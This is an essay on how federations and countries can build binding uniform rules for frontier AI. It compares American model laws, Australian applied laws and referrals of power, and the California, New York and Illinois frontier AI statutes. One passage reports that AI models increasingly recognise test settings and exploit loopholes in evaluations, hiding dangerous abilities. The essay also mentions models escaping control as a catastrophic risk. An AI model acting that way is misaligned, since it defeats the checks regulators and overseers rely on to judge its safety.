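# Building binding uniform AI rules without a central authority that can impose them

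## Uniform rules where the centre cannot or does not legislate

A federation is a country whose constitution divides the power to make law between a central government and member states, called provinces in Canada, cantons in Switzerland and Länder in Germany. In most federations, some subjects seem to call for one rule everywhere, but the central government cannot or does not legislate on them. Member states have long tried to fill such gaps by making uniform rules among themselves, sometimes with the central government's help. Advanced artificial intelligence now poses the same problem within federations and also between countries, which have no central legislature above them.

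A small number of developers make frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and each offers much the same product everywhere. OpenAI, for example, is based in San Francisco and serves users in all fifty US states. A legislature might want such a company to test, before release, whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help.

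Suppose 49 states require the test and Nevada does not. The 49 can still punish a company that sells an untested model to their own residents. But they cannot stop a company from training and releasing one in Nevada, and a pathogen made there with the model's help could spread to other states. If the company also publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can download and run it, and the other states have very little control over the copies. So a single lax jurisdiction can undo much of what the rest have done, and it may well attract some business by being lax.

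### Who may make the rule

Many federal constitutions give the centre a list of subjects and leave the rest to the member states. Australia's, in force since 1901, does this in section 51, which sets out 39 powers of the Commonwealth (the central government), including trade between the states, taxation, postal and telephone services, bankruptcy, marriage and trading corporations. The list does not include schools or the licensing of doctors and nurses, so the state parliaments keep the powers they had over these before federation. The states may also legislate on most of the listed subjects, but under section 109 a valid Commonwealth law overrides a conflicting state law.

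The US Constitution lists fewer central powers, and the Tenth Amendment, ratified in 1791, reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the centre nor denies to the states. Canada, by contrast, leaves the remainder to the centre. The courts decide how far each listed power extends. Congress may regulate commerce "among the several States", and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court held that this power covered even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because such growing, taken together, affects a national market. Ten years earlier, in *United States v. Lopez*, the Court had held that Congress could not use the commerce power to ban guns near schools, because carrying a gun there is not an economic activity.

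A company that buys chips from other states and sells a model to customers across the country falls well within that limit, so Congress could regulate most AI development. It could not order state legislatures to do so instead, because the Court has held since 1992 that Congress may not command a state to enact a federal programme.

The centre may lack the power to make a uniform rule, or it may have the power and not use it. The Australian Commonwealth cannot, on its own authority, set up a general licensing scheme for doctors and nurses. The registration of health practitioners is the standard example of a state matter in the Parliamentary Counsel's Committee's *Protocol on Drafting National Uniform Legislation* (2018), a manual by the heads of Australia's and New Zealand's legislative drafting offices. The US Congress could make a general rule for AI but has not. The *Protocol* also provides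 for mixed cases, in which the Commonwealth legislates as far as its powers go and the states enact the same text for the rest.

By early December 2026, Congress had still passed no general AI statute, only narrower ones such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The obstacle was political. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. The same week, NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that members disagreed about whether the task was theirs. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted the laboratories to regulate themselves. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said, warning that the United States would lose its lead over China under a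 moratorium. His objection was about policy, and he did not raise the limits of the commerce power.

The November elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress. In a letter dated 19 November, the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was acting too slowly and asked that the next majority leader have a plan from the first day, covering outside evaluation of models and the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). By 4 December, Democrats were arguing that the speed of AI development demanded action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). But the bills were still in committee, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) noted. The new Congress would not convene until January, and Trump could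 still veto its bills.

Where the centre cannot act, member states that want one rule have to make it themselves, lend the centre the power or amend the constitution, and whatever they make is fairly safe from being overridden. Where the centre can act but has not, it can later override anything the states build. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that American states have gone on passing AI laws, while Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would displace such laws for three years. State legislators therefore cannot be sure that a common text they negotiate will survive the next session of Congress. Countries are in the same position as member states whose centre cannot act, but more completely, because they have no centre that might step in later.

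### Binding on whom?

A rule on AI binds firms when a court or regulator somewhere can penalise them for breaking it. Most of what AI developers do about risk has no such force behind it. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues class most risk management as voluntary, but add that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements.

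A rule binds a government when that government has promised to keep it and someone else can enforce the promise. A court can rule against the government, the centre can withhold money, or the other parties can take an agreed step in response.

A uniform rule can bind firms or governments without binding both. When a state parliament enacts a recommended text, firms in that state must obey it, but the parliament has made no promise to keep it and may amend or repeal it the following year. The Parliamentary Counsel's Committee says that each jurisdiction decides whether to follow the national model when it legislates. Even when Australian states hand a power to the Commonwealth, the usual wording lets the state's governor end the arrangement. If a country ratifies a treaty but never changes its domestic law, the government is bound, but firms may be free to carry on as before.

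Rules for frontier AI need to bind both firms and governments. Only a duty on firms changes how anyone trains or tests a model, and unless governments are also bound, they can drop that duty as soon as it becomes expensive.

### When leaving pays

How tightly governments need to be bound depends on the problem the common rule is meant to solve. For example, two neighbouring member states, A and B, might each have to choose which side of the road to drive on. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

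| | B drives on the left | B drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A drives on the left | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A drives on the right | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both states drive on the same side and A alone switches, A's payoff falls from 3 to 0. This is a coordination problem, and once the states have settled on a rule, it is more or less self-enforcing. They may still disagree over which rule to adopt. Suppose A already owns buses with doors suited to driving on the left, so it gets 4 from a common left-hand rule and only 2 from a common right-hand one. A will argue hard for the left and may hold out for a while. But if B refuses to change, A does better to join B and get 2 than to stay on the left and get 0, and it then has no reason to leave. In fields like this, agreement is likely to come slowly, but few states are likely to abandon it.

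A costly safety duty is different. Suppose the duty costs each state that imposes it 3 in compliance and lost investment, and reduces a danger shared by states A and B by an amount worth 2 to each of them. If both impose it, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only A does, A gets 2 − 3 = −1, while B gets 2 at no cost.

| | B keeps the duty | B drops the duty |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the duty | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
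| A drops the duty | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it drops the duty. It gets 2 rather than 1 if B keeps the duty, and 0 rather than −1 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop the duty and get 0, when each could have had 1. This is a cooperation problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Adding more states does not solve it. If fifty states all keep the duty, each gets 2 × 50 − 3 = 97, but a state that drops it while the others keep it gets 2 × 49 = 98.

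Changing the payoffs can solve this problem. If the centre pays 1.5 to every state that keeps the duty, keeping it is the better choice whether the neighbour keeps it (2.5 against 2) or not (0.5 against 0). A market-access condition, under which states with the duty shut out products from any state without it, is only a partial solution. Suppose exclusion lowers a state's payoff by 2. Leaving a working scheme then brings 2 − 2 = 0 instead of 1, so nobody leaves. But a state that adopts the duty alone still gets −1, so the condition can sustain a scheme and cannot start one. A minimum-participation clause helps because it brings an agreement into force only when enough parties have joined, so the first signatory avoids the −1.

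The prospect of retaliation over time can also help. If B responds to A's departure by dropping the duty too, A gains 2 in the first year and nothing afterwards. Staying would have earned A 1 every year, so by the third year A is worse off for leaving. This threat is believable between two states but much less so among fifty, because 49 states would be unlikely to abandon a safety rule they value just to punish one state for leaving.

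The table gives a more favourable picture of frontier AI than the Nevada case did, because in the table each state's duty does some good by itself. Suppose instead that the danger falls only if both states act, so that a duty in one state alone costs 3 and achieves nothing. A complete scheme is then easier to keep, because a state that leaves ends the benefit for both states and drops from 1 to 0 itself. But if leaving also attracts a developer whose business is worth 2, leaving again beats staying, 2 against 1, and the state that keeps its duty is left at −3. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how readily developers would move and how much damage one badly tested model could do, and neither is well known.

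### The methods and how to judge them

Federations have relied on six main methods. A model law is a recommended text that has no force until a legislature enacts it, with or without changes; Australians call the result mirror legislation. An applied law is a text that one legislature enacts and others put into force by reference, often including any later amendments by the first legislature. In a referral, member states grant the centre the power to legislate on a named matter, as section 51(xxxvii) of the Australian Constitution expressly allows. A compact is a binding agreement between member states, usually enacted as a statute in each. Under mutual recognition, jurisdictions accept goods, licences or approvals that are lawful in another, so they need no common rule. A conditional grant is money that a government receives only if it adopts or enforces a stated rule, and it lets a well-funded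 centre secure rules on subjects where it has no power to impose them.

Judging how well any of these schemes has worked takes four measures. The first is uptake, the share of eligible jurisdictions that adopt a scheme. It is the easiest to count, but it can overstate success. Adoption of a frontier AI rule by forty-five of the fifty states would mean little if California were among the missing five. Refusing to join a scheme is holding out, as distinct from defection, which is departing from a scheme after adopting it.

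Drift is a gradual form of defection in which jurisdictions formally remain in a scheme while their versions of the rule grow apart. The obvious cause is an amendment that some legislatures pass and others neglect. Rules on AI will probably need frequent amendment because the models change quickly and, as Bengio and colleagues stress, evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Comparing texts will not reveal every difference, because, as the Parliamentary Counsel's Committee warns, an offence in identical words can mean different things in different parts of Australia. The Commonwealth and the two mainland territories have a criminal code that reads a requirement of intention or recklessness into an offence when the text mentions no mental element, and the other jurisdictions do not follow that code.

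Formal exit, by repeal or withdrawal, is easy to date because it leaves a public record. Counting only formal exits understates a scheme's problems, because a government that no longer wants a rule can usually stop applying it without the embarrassment of repealing it.

The remaining question is whether officials enforce the rule on the books by inspecting, prosecuting and fining. In a cooperation problem, weak enforcement is the easiest way for a government to cheat, since it keeps the credit for the law and spares its firms the cost of complying. Weak enforcement is also hard for the other parties to see, and AI makes it harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities can go undetected. A regulator could therefore enforce a testing duty to the letter and still pass a dangerous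 model, and outsiders would struggle to tell it from a regulator that was not trying.

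## Model laws that each member state enacts for itself

A member state gives up less by adopting a model law than by joining any other kind of uniform scheme, because its legislature remains free to change or repeal the text. Model laws should therefore work well for coordination problems and badly where a state gains by departing from the common text. American and Australian experience mostly fits that expectation, but many uniform laws also diverge between states because legislatures neglect to enact updates.

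### From a committee to fifty statutes

The main American source of model laws is the Uniform Law Commission, a body of more than 300 lawyers, judges, legislators and law professors. The states appoint them, and they work unpaid. Seven states sent members to its first meeting in 1892, and every state had joined by 1912. According to *Wisconsin’s Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (Gary and Rosenberg, 2021), the founders feared that if state laws kept conflicting, Congress would impose its own.

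A commissioner, bar association, government agency or industry group can propose a project. The Commission may give the idea to a study committee, which researches the subject and asks interested groups whether they would support or oppose an act. If the Commission's executive committee approves the project, a drafting committee takes over. An expert called the reporter, usually a law professor, writes most of the text, working with commissioners from several states and an adviser from the American Bar Association. Affected industries send observers, who can speak at the meetings. The committee usually meets for two or three long weekends a year. Study takes at least a year and drafting at least two.

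All the commissioners meet each summer to debate the drafting committee's text, which the committee reads to them line by line. An act normally has to get through two of these meetings before the state delegations vote on it. Each state has one vote, and approval requires a majority of the states present and at least twenty states. Approval makes the text an official recommendation, which binds no legislature.

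The commissioners then go home and try to get the act enacted, unless they think it unsuitable for their state. Gary and Rosenberg describe how this works in Wisconsin, where the state's delegation first asks practising lawyers and the affected agencies for comments. By tradition, the delegation does not push acts that look politically controversial or that would cost the state significant money without new funding. Legislative drafters then fit the act into the existing statutes, and the legislature can amend the bill like any other. Lawyers often ask to keep some exception they are used to. Most changes are minor, but Gary and Rosenberg acknowledge that some are so pervasive that the result may no longer count as an enactment of the uniform act. The Commission's staff or the drafting committee decides which laws count, and includes some that are only substantially similar.

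Once the statutes are in force, each state's courts interpret them separately, and the US Supreme Court does not correct a state court's reading of state law. Uniform acts usually include a section requiring judges to consider the need for uniformity, and judges do cite decisions from other states, but they can still disagree about identical words. For example, if a buyer's order form offers a two-year warranty and the seller's acceptance form offers ninety days, the buyer and seller may still have a contract under the Uniform Commercial Code. Most state courts strike out both terms and apply the code's default rule, while some enforce the term in the form that came first.

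### Four American outcomes

The Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, bank payments, secured loans and other commercial dealings, is the Commission's greatest success. The Commission approved it in 1951, and every state eventually adopted all or part of it, though Louisiana still has its own law of sales. Gary and Rosenberg report that the extent of the states' changes troubled the original drafters, but a bank in Ohio can lend against a warehouse of goods in Indiana under broadly the same rules as at home. Banks and merchants in every state benefit from this, so the legislatures had little reason to reject it.

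By contrast, no state enacted the revision of the code's sales and leasing articles. The Commission approved it in 2002, and the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges that co-sponsors the code, followed in 2003. Industry groups opposed it, and the two sponsors withdrew it in 2011. The old sales article was still in force almost everywhere and worked tolerably well, so legislators who ignored the revision lost nothing and avoided a fight.

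Some states went further and legislated against a uniform act. The Commission approved the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act in 1999 to govern contracts for software and online information. Consumer groups, libraries and many state attorneys general opposed it, partly because it helped software companies enforce terms that customers saw only after paying. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, both in 2000. But a software company based anywhere could write into its licence that Virginia law applied, and so use the act against customers in states that had rejected it. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed what lawyers called bomb-shelter laws to protect their residents from such clauses. In 2003 the Commission stopped promoting the act.

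The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code set rules for cryptocurrencies, electronic promissory notes and similar assets, including what rights a buyer gets and how a lender can secure a claim. When New York enacted them in December 2025, it joined 32 other states and the District of Columbia, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025). Seventeen states still had not adopted them more than three years after the Uniform Law Commission's vote, even though the subject was technical and banks wanted the change. Part of the delay was political. In 2023 Governor Kristi Noem of South Dakota vetoed a bill to adopt the amendments, arguing that their definition of money excluded cryptocurrencies but left room for a digital currency issued by a central bank. The same year, Florida wrote its own definition into its commercial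 code to exclude central bank digital currencies.

### The Australian versions

Until 2006 each Australian state and territory had its own defamation law, so a national newspaper had to check one article against eight sets of rules. The attorneys-general of the states and territories agreed on model provisions, and all eight legislatures enacted them. The six state acts took effect on 1 January 2006, and the two territory acts followed within four months. The texts differed slightly from the start. Tasmania, for example, left out the section that bars lawsuits over the defamation of a dead person.

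The common text stayed largely uniform for about fifteen years. In July 2020 the attorneys-general agreed on the first major amendments, which introduced a public-interest defence and required claimants to prove serious harm to their reputation. New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland, South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory brought them into force together a year later, and Tasmania followed in late 2021. Western Australia and the Northern Territory still had not done so in July 2024, when New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory began applying a second round of amendments, on the liability of websites for what their users post.

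These gaps can decide a case. In 2023, a Perth doctor whose reputation had suffered mainly in Western Australia could sue a newspaper without proving serious harm, while a Sydney doctor suing over the same article had to prove it.

Australia's uniform evidence acts have never covered the whole country. The Commonwealth and New South Wales passed nearly identical acts in 1995 on what courts may admit as evidence. Tasmania enacted the text in 2001, Victoria in 2008, and the two territories in 2011. Queensland, South Australia and Western Australia kept their own evidence law for three decades, and only Western Australia has since moved towards the uniform text. Joining probably offered them too little benefit to justify the effort. Criminal trials in Brisbane and Sydney do not need to follow the same rules, and judges and barristers would have had to relearn a subject they use every day.

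Where the uniform text did apply, the courts of appeal in New South Wales and Victoria disagreed about one of its basic tests. The New South Wales court held that a judge deciding whether evidence is useful enough to admit must assume that the jury will believe it, while the Victorian court held that the judge must consider how reliable it is. The High Court of Australia, which hears appeals on state as well as Commonwealth law, settled the question in favour of New South Wales in *IMM v The Queen* (2016). American states have no court that can settle such disagreements about their uniform acts.

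### Why differences enter at the first revision

States usually have stronger reasons to enact a model law than to revise it later. At first, businesses are complaining about inconsistent laws, ministers or commissioners have just agreed on a text, and a legislator can take credit for fixing the problem. When a revision is proposed, the old text still works, the improvement is often technical, and a legislature can ignore it without taking a vote. By then each state may also have amended the original or developed its own case law, so the new wording no longer fits every state's law equally well. After three Australian law reform commissions recommended changes to the evidence acts in 2005, New South Wales legislated in 2007, the Commonwealth in 2008 and Tasmania in 2010.

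Differences between states accumulate even if most legislatures are fairly diligent. Suppose all fifty American states enact a text and its sponsors then revise it three times. If each state has a 90 per cent chance of enacting each revision, and the chances are independent, about 36 states (50 × 0.9³) will end up with the current version. Each of the rest will have one of the seven other possible combinations of revisions. If the same five states miss every revision, 45 will be up to date, so the number depends on how far the states that miss each revision overlap.

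Outside pressure can keep states' laws uniform when a model law is revised. Every state has enacted the Commission's act on enforcing child support across state lines and later updated it, but Congress had made federal funding depend on both steps.

### Frontier AI: a model law without a commission

Other states copied California's frontier AI law, as no commission had drafted a model law on the subject. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

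California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each of these large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, protects unreleased model weights from theft, and manages risks from models that it uses only internally. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an autonomous cyberattack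 or serious crime, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety methods and makes it illegal to depart from them, but it does not prescribe any particular test or level of safety. Two developers could therefore work to quite different standards even if every state enacted the same text. A state that wanted every new model tested for its usefulness in making biological weapons would have to add that requirement.

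New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original version barred companies from deploying models in New York that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury, and it had broader incident reporting requirements and higher fines than California's law. New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, according to the accounting firm KPMG, and Governor Kathy Hochul pressed the sponsors to bring the text closer to SB 53. She signed the act on 19 December 2025. The legislature then passed the agreed changes as a separate amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026).

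The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, brought New York closer to uniformity by using California's definitions almost word for word and dropping the ban on unreasonably risky models, which had been New York's strictest rule. Hochul did not explain the change publicly, but Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, think the likely reason is that the California approach seemed less exposed to an industry backlash.

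Illinois was next, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, just over nine months after SB 53 became law. It uses the same definitions, covers the same ten subjects, and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit a significant step beyond the other two laws. The main provisions compare as follows; the Illinois fines come from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

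| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same threshold, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same threshold |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety plan | Ten subjects | Same ten subjects | Same ten subjects, from 2028 |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | As in New York |
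| Reporting an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
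| First official review of the law | By January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The table leaves out some smaller differences. New York requires the plan to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, while California and Illinois ask only how the developer approaches it. The California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers inside AI companies. New York's RAISE Act has no such provision, and Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest this is probably because other New York law may already cover them. New York also bills the large developers for the cost of running its new office and requires them to file a disclosure statement every two years, with a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

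A developer that sells the same model in all three states has to meet the strictest version of each duty. It must report a critical incident to New York within 72 hours, so the fifteen days that California allows are of little use to it. Illinois's audit will examine a safety plan that the company has probably written for all three states. Because a company can obey all three laws at once, they work more like a single rule than the table suggests. Differences in commercial law cause more trouble, since two states' laws may name different owners for the same asset.

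The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a business that only just counts as a large developer, with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the biggest laboratories. A firm could treat the fine as a cost of doing business, although it would also have to explain in public why it had broken its own safety plan.

In October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still counted only three of the fifty states, California, New York and Illinois, that had enacted such laws. Legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced similar bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists one in Massachusetts. The count understates the reach of the rules, because New York's act applies to any covered model that a company deploys in the state, wherever the company is based, and few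 large developers would give up New York.

OpenAI, which had opposed earlier state bills, endorsed the Illinois one. It described the result as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a national standard, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. The idea has some support in Washington too, where the House draft would displace some state laws for three years but give federal force to much of the state model, including independent audits, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

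The three states' next difficulty is likely to be the first revision of their laws, because no one is responsible for drafting one amendment for all of them. The Uniform Law Commission would at least have done that. By January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's first review is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that, and each review goes to that state's own leaders. Suppose California raises the threshold to 10²⁷ operations in 2027 and the others leave theirs alone. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would then have to report incidents to New York and Illinois but not to California. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, without a vote of the legislature.

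Only domestic politics stops a state from weakening its law later. In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American statute on high-risk AI systems, covering decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Colorado postponed its own law and then, in 2026, replaced many of its duties with a narrower scheme based on disclosure and consumer rights. Businesses had lobbied against the original act, which would probably have been easier to defend if other large states had passed the same text.

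### Rival texts

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses, finished a *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* in August 2024. It lets a company apply for a regulatory sandbox, an agreement that relaxes particular state rules for a limited time and number of users. State officials can then see how the product performs and which rules they need. The model imposes no safety duties on developers. A Cato Institute survey of state AI laws found that it appeared to have influenced several states.

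That influence is hard to measure. Texas set up a sandbox in 2025 in which companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months. Utah has one too, but the two differ considerably. Utah's governor signed the state's AI act in March 2024, five months before the Council finished its model, so Utah cannot have copied the finished text. A state could in principle enact both SB 53 and the Council's bill, since SB 53 covers a handful of very large developers and the Council's bill is mainly for firms trying out new products. The state would only need to ensure that no sandbox agreement could waive the catastrophic-risk duties.

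The Uniform Law Commission itself has done little on AI. Its *Study Committees* page lists one group on the use of AI by state government, which is to decide whether an act is needed and feasible. The Commission also has a committee on neural data, but none on the developers of frontier models. The new projects announced in February in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2026) included deed fraud and the custody of pets after divorce. The Commission is cautious about AI because it generally avoids subjects that are politically controversial or on which its acts are unlikely to be widely adopted, and the president and several governors openly disagree about state AI laws.

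The Commission is also slow compared with AI development. If it approved drafting an act on state governments' use of AI at the start of 2027, the two-year minimum would mean that legislatures received the finished text in 2029 at the earliest. States that want rules sooner will write their own and may keep them. Wisconsin passed a law on limited liability companies in the 1990s, before the Commission had finished its uniform act on them, and by 2021 it had enacted neither that act nor the revised version.

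## One text applied in several states, and powers lent to the centre

Model laws drift apart largely because every legislature has to enact every amendment. Australian states avoid this by applying one parliament's law along with its later amendments, or by referring powers to the Commonwealth. Both methods have kept texts uniform through many revisions, and they leave state parliaments with much less to decide.

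### Queensland's text in the other states

Until 2010 each Australian state and territory registered its own doctors, nurses and other health workers. In March 2008 the state, territory and Commonwealth governments signed an agreement to replace these systems with a national one. Queensland's parliament then enacted the Health Practitioner Regulation National Law as a schedule to one of its acts. Most other parliaments passed short acts applying the schedule as a law of their own state or territory. The scheme started on 1 July 2010.

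A shared text has to make sense wherever it applies. The Parliamentary Counsel's Committee tells drafters to write "this jurisdiction" or "the court" without naming a place, and each applying act then supplies the local meaning. A doctor in Melbourne therefore obeys a Victorian law whose wording is set out in a Queensland statute.

The wording stays the same because most of the applying acts adopt the schedule "as in force from time to time". Amendments begin with the health ministers of all the governments. In February 2022, for example, they agreed on a package of changes. Queensland's act making the changes received assent on 21 October, according to PM Lawyers' *Significant Changes to the Health Practitioner Regulation National Law* (2022), and most other states and territories needed no bill of their own. The procedure varies slightly. HWL Ebsworth's *Health Practitioner Regulation National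 Law and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024* notes that New South Wales and South Australia adopt each change by regulation, and that Western Australia's governor has to issue a proclamation.

One national agency, Ahpra, runs the scheme with a board for each profession. It keeps a single register, so a nurse who registers in Hobart can work in Darwin. Complaint handling is less uniform, because New South Wales kept its own system and Queensland set up a separate health ombudsman in 2014.

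An applied law would solve the revision problem that the three American frontier AI laws will soon face. If New York and Illinois had applied California's definitions, including any later amendments, an increase in California's computing threshold would take effect in all three states on the same day. Many states already tie their income tax to the federal code in this way. But some state courts have struck down statutes that adopted future changes to federal law, holding that a legislature may not delegate its power in this way, and the same reasoning would apply to future changes to California's law. New York's legislators would also have to trust California's judgement on every later amendment.

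### States that would not agree in advance

Western Australia has a general policy against adopting amendments that its parliament has not seen. The Parliamentary Counsel's Committee reports that the state instead enacts its own consistent legislation and passes an amending act whenever the shared text changes. An applied law therefore worked like a model law in Western Australia, with the usual delays. In September 2023 Queensland restricted the title "surgeon" to doctors with specialist surgical training, mainly because of injuries to cosmetic surgery patients. Western Australia's restriction started in May 2024. In the eight months between, a doctor without that training could advertise as a cosmetic surgeon in Perth but not in Brisbane.

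The restriction came with Western Australia's *Health Practitioner Regulation National Law Application Act 2024*, which replaced the state's separate copy of the law with Queensland's text as of 10 October 2023. PM Lawyers' *New National Law* explains that later Queensland amendments can also apply there unless the Western Australian parliament disallows them. Ahpra's *Greater protections for WA patients* (2024) adds that the state can still make its own modifications. Parliament now has to vote only if it objects, so an agreed change no longer waits for a place in the legislative timetable.

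Applied laws do less to bring in states that do not want the common rule. Queensland also hosts the Heavy Vehicle National Law, which since 2014 has set rules for trucks over 4.5 tonnes, including rules on loads and driver fatigue. Six states and territories take part. Western Australia and the Northern Territory, which have about 12 per cent of Australia's people but half its land, have stayed out and kept rules made for their own long distances and very long trucks. A driver taking freight from Adelaide to Perth has to switch to different rules on working hours at the border.

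States that stay out do little harm to the others here, because a truck is subject to the law of whichever state it is in. Two states staying out would weaken a common AI rule much more.

The participating states depend heavily on the host parliament. If Queensland's parliament rejected an amendment that every minister had approved, no state would get it. If it passed an amendment that the ministers had not approved, the change could reach other states automatically, and their parliaments would have to legislate to keep it out. The ministers' agreement makes this unlikely, but it cannot control how members of the Queensland parliament vote.

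### Company law: a scheme that broke down in court

Australia's company law was an applied law for ten years, until the High Court cast doubt on how the Commonwealth was running it. The Constitution gives the Commonwealth power over trading and financial corporations "formed within the limits of the Commonwealth". In 1989 the Commonwealth tried to use that power to pass a complete company law for the country. The following year the High Court held that the power allowed the Commonwealth to regulate such companies but not to create them.

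The governments worked around the ruling. The Parliament of Australia's *Corporations Legislation Amendment Act 1990* (1990) turned the national act into a law for the Australian Capital Territory, where the Commonwealth can legislate on anything. From 1 January 1991 every state and the Northern Territory applied that law as its own, including later amendments. According to the explanatory note to New South Wales Parliament's *Corporations (Commonwealth Powers) Bill 2001* (2001), the Commonwealth's company regulator, prosecutors and police enforced the law, the Federal Court could hear cases under it, and a council of ministers had to approve any Commonwealth change to the core of company law.

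In *Re Wakim* (1999), the High Court held that states could not give their own jurisdiction to federal courts. Because company law now applied in each state as state law, the Federal Court could no longer hear most disputes about it. In *R v Hughes* (2000), the Court indicated that a Commonwealth officer, such as a prosecutor, could not carry out a duty under state law that might harm someone's rights unless one of the Commonwealth's own powers supported it. Hughes had allegedly offered investments in the United States, so the Commonwealth's power over overseas trade supported his prosecution. The Court did not decide whether prosecutions without such a link would be valid, so anyone charged over a purely local company could now raise the question.

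The weakness was in using Commonwealth courts and officials to enforce state law. Ahpra avoids this problem because the states and territories created it under their own laws and it is not a Commonwealth agency.

### The loan of 2001

The states responded by referring company law to the Commonwealth under section 51(xxxvii) of the Constitution. The resulting law applies only in states that refer the matter or later adopt the law. After the referral, company law was Commonwealth law, so Commonwealth courts and officials could enforce it.

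Each state made two grants. The text reference let the Commonwealth enact, in substantially the same words, two bills that the New South Wales government had already tabled in the state's parliament. The amendment reference covered companies and financial products more broadly, but only for direct changes to the two resulting acts. The Commonwealth could therefore rewrite company law but could not use this grant to support an unrelated statute. The states also ruled out amendments made mainly to regulate industrial relations. Even Western Australia made both grants, in its *Corporations (Commonwealth Powers) Act 2001*, which took effect sixteen days before the new company law did.

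The referrals were to expire after five years. Under New South Wales' *Corporations (Commonwealth Powers) Act 2001*, the governor, acting on the government's advice, can postpone the expiry date by proclamation. The governor can also end the referral early on at least six months' notice, or end only the amendment reference, which would leave the existing law in force but stop the Commonwealth from using that reference to change it.

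The states extended the referral by five years each time in 2006, 2011 and 2016. New South Wales' *Corporations (Commonwealth Powers) Proclamation 2021* (2021) then extended it by ten years, to 15 July 2031. The Victorian Government's *Proclamation under section 6(1)* (2021) and Tasmania's *Proclamation under the Corporations (Commonwealth Powers) Act 2001* (2021) set the same expiry date. Tasmania's proclamation appeared in the official gazette one day before the referral was due to expire.

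No state has withdrawn its referral. The New South Wales explanatory note suggested that a state could do so if the Commonwealth amended company law without following the agreed procedure, but this would be a drastic response to one bad amendment. Ledda, in *Referring Legislative Matters to the Commonwealth*, concludes that the Commonwealth law could create no new rights or duties in a state that had left. It is less clear what would happen to an unfinished prosecution there. The Commonwealth could also re-enact much of company law under its own powers, so it would lose less than the state might hope.

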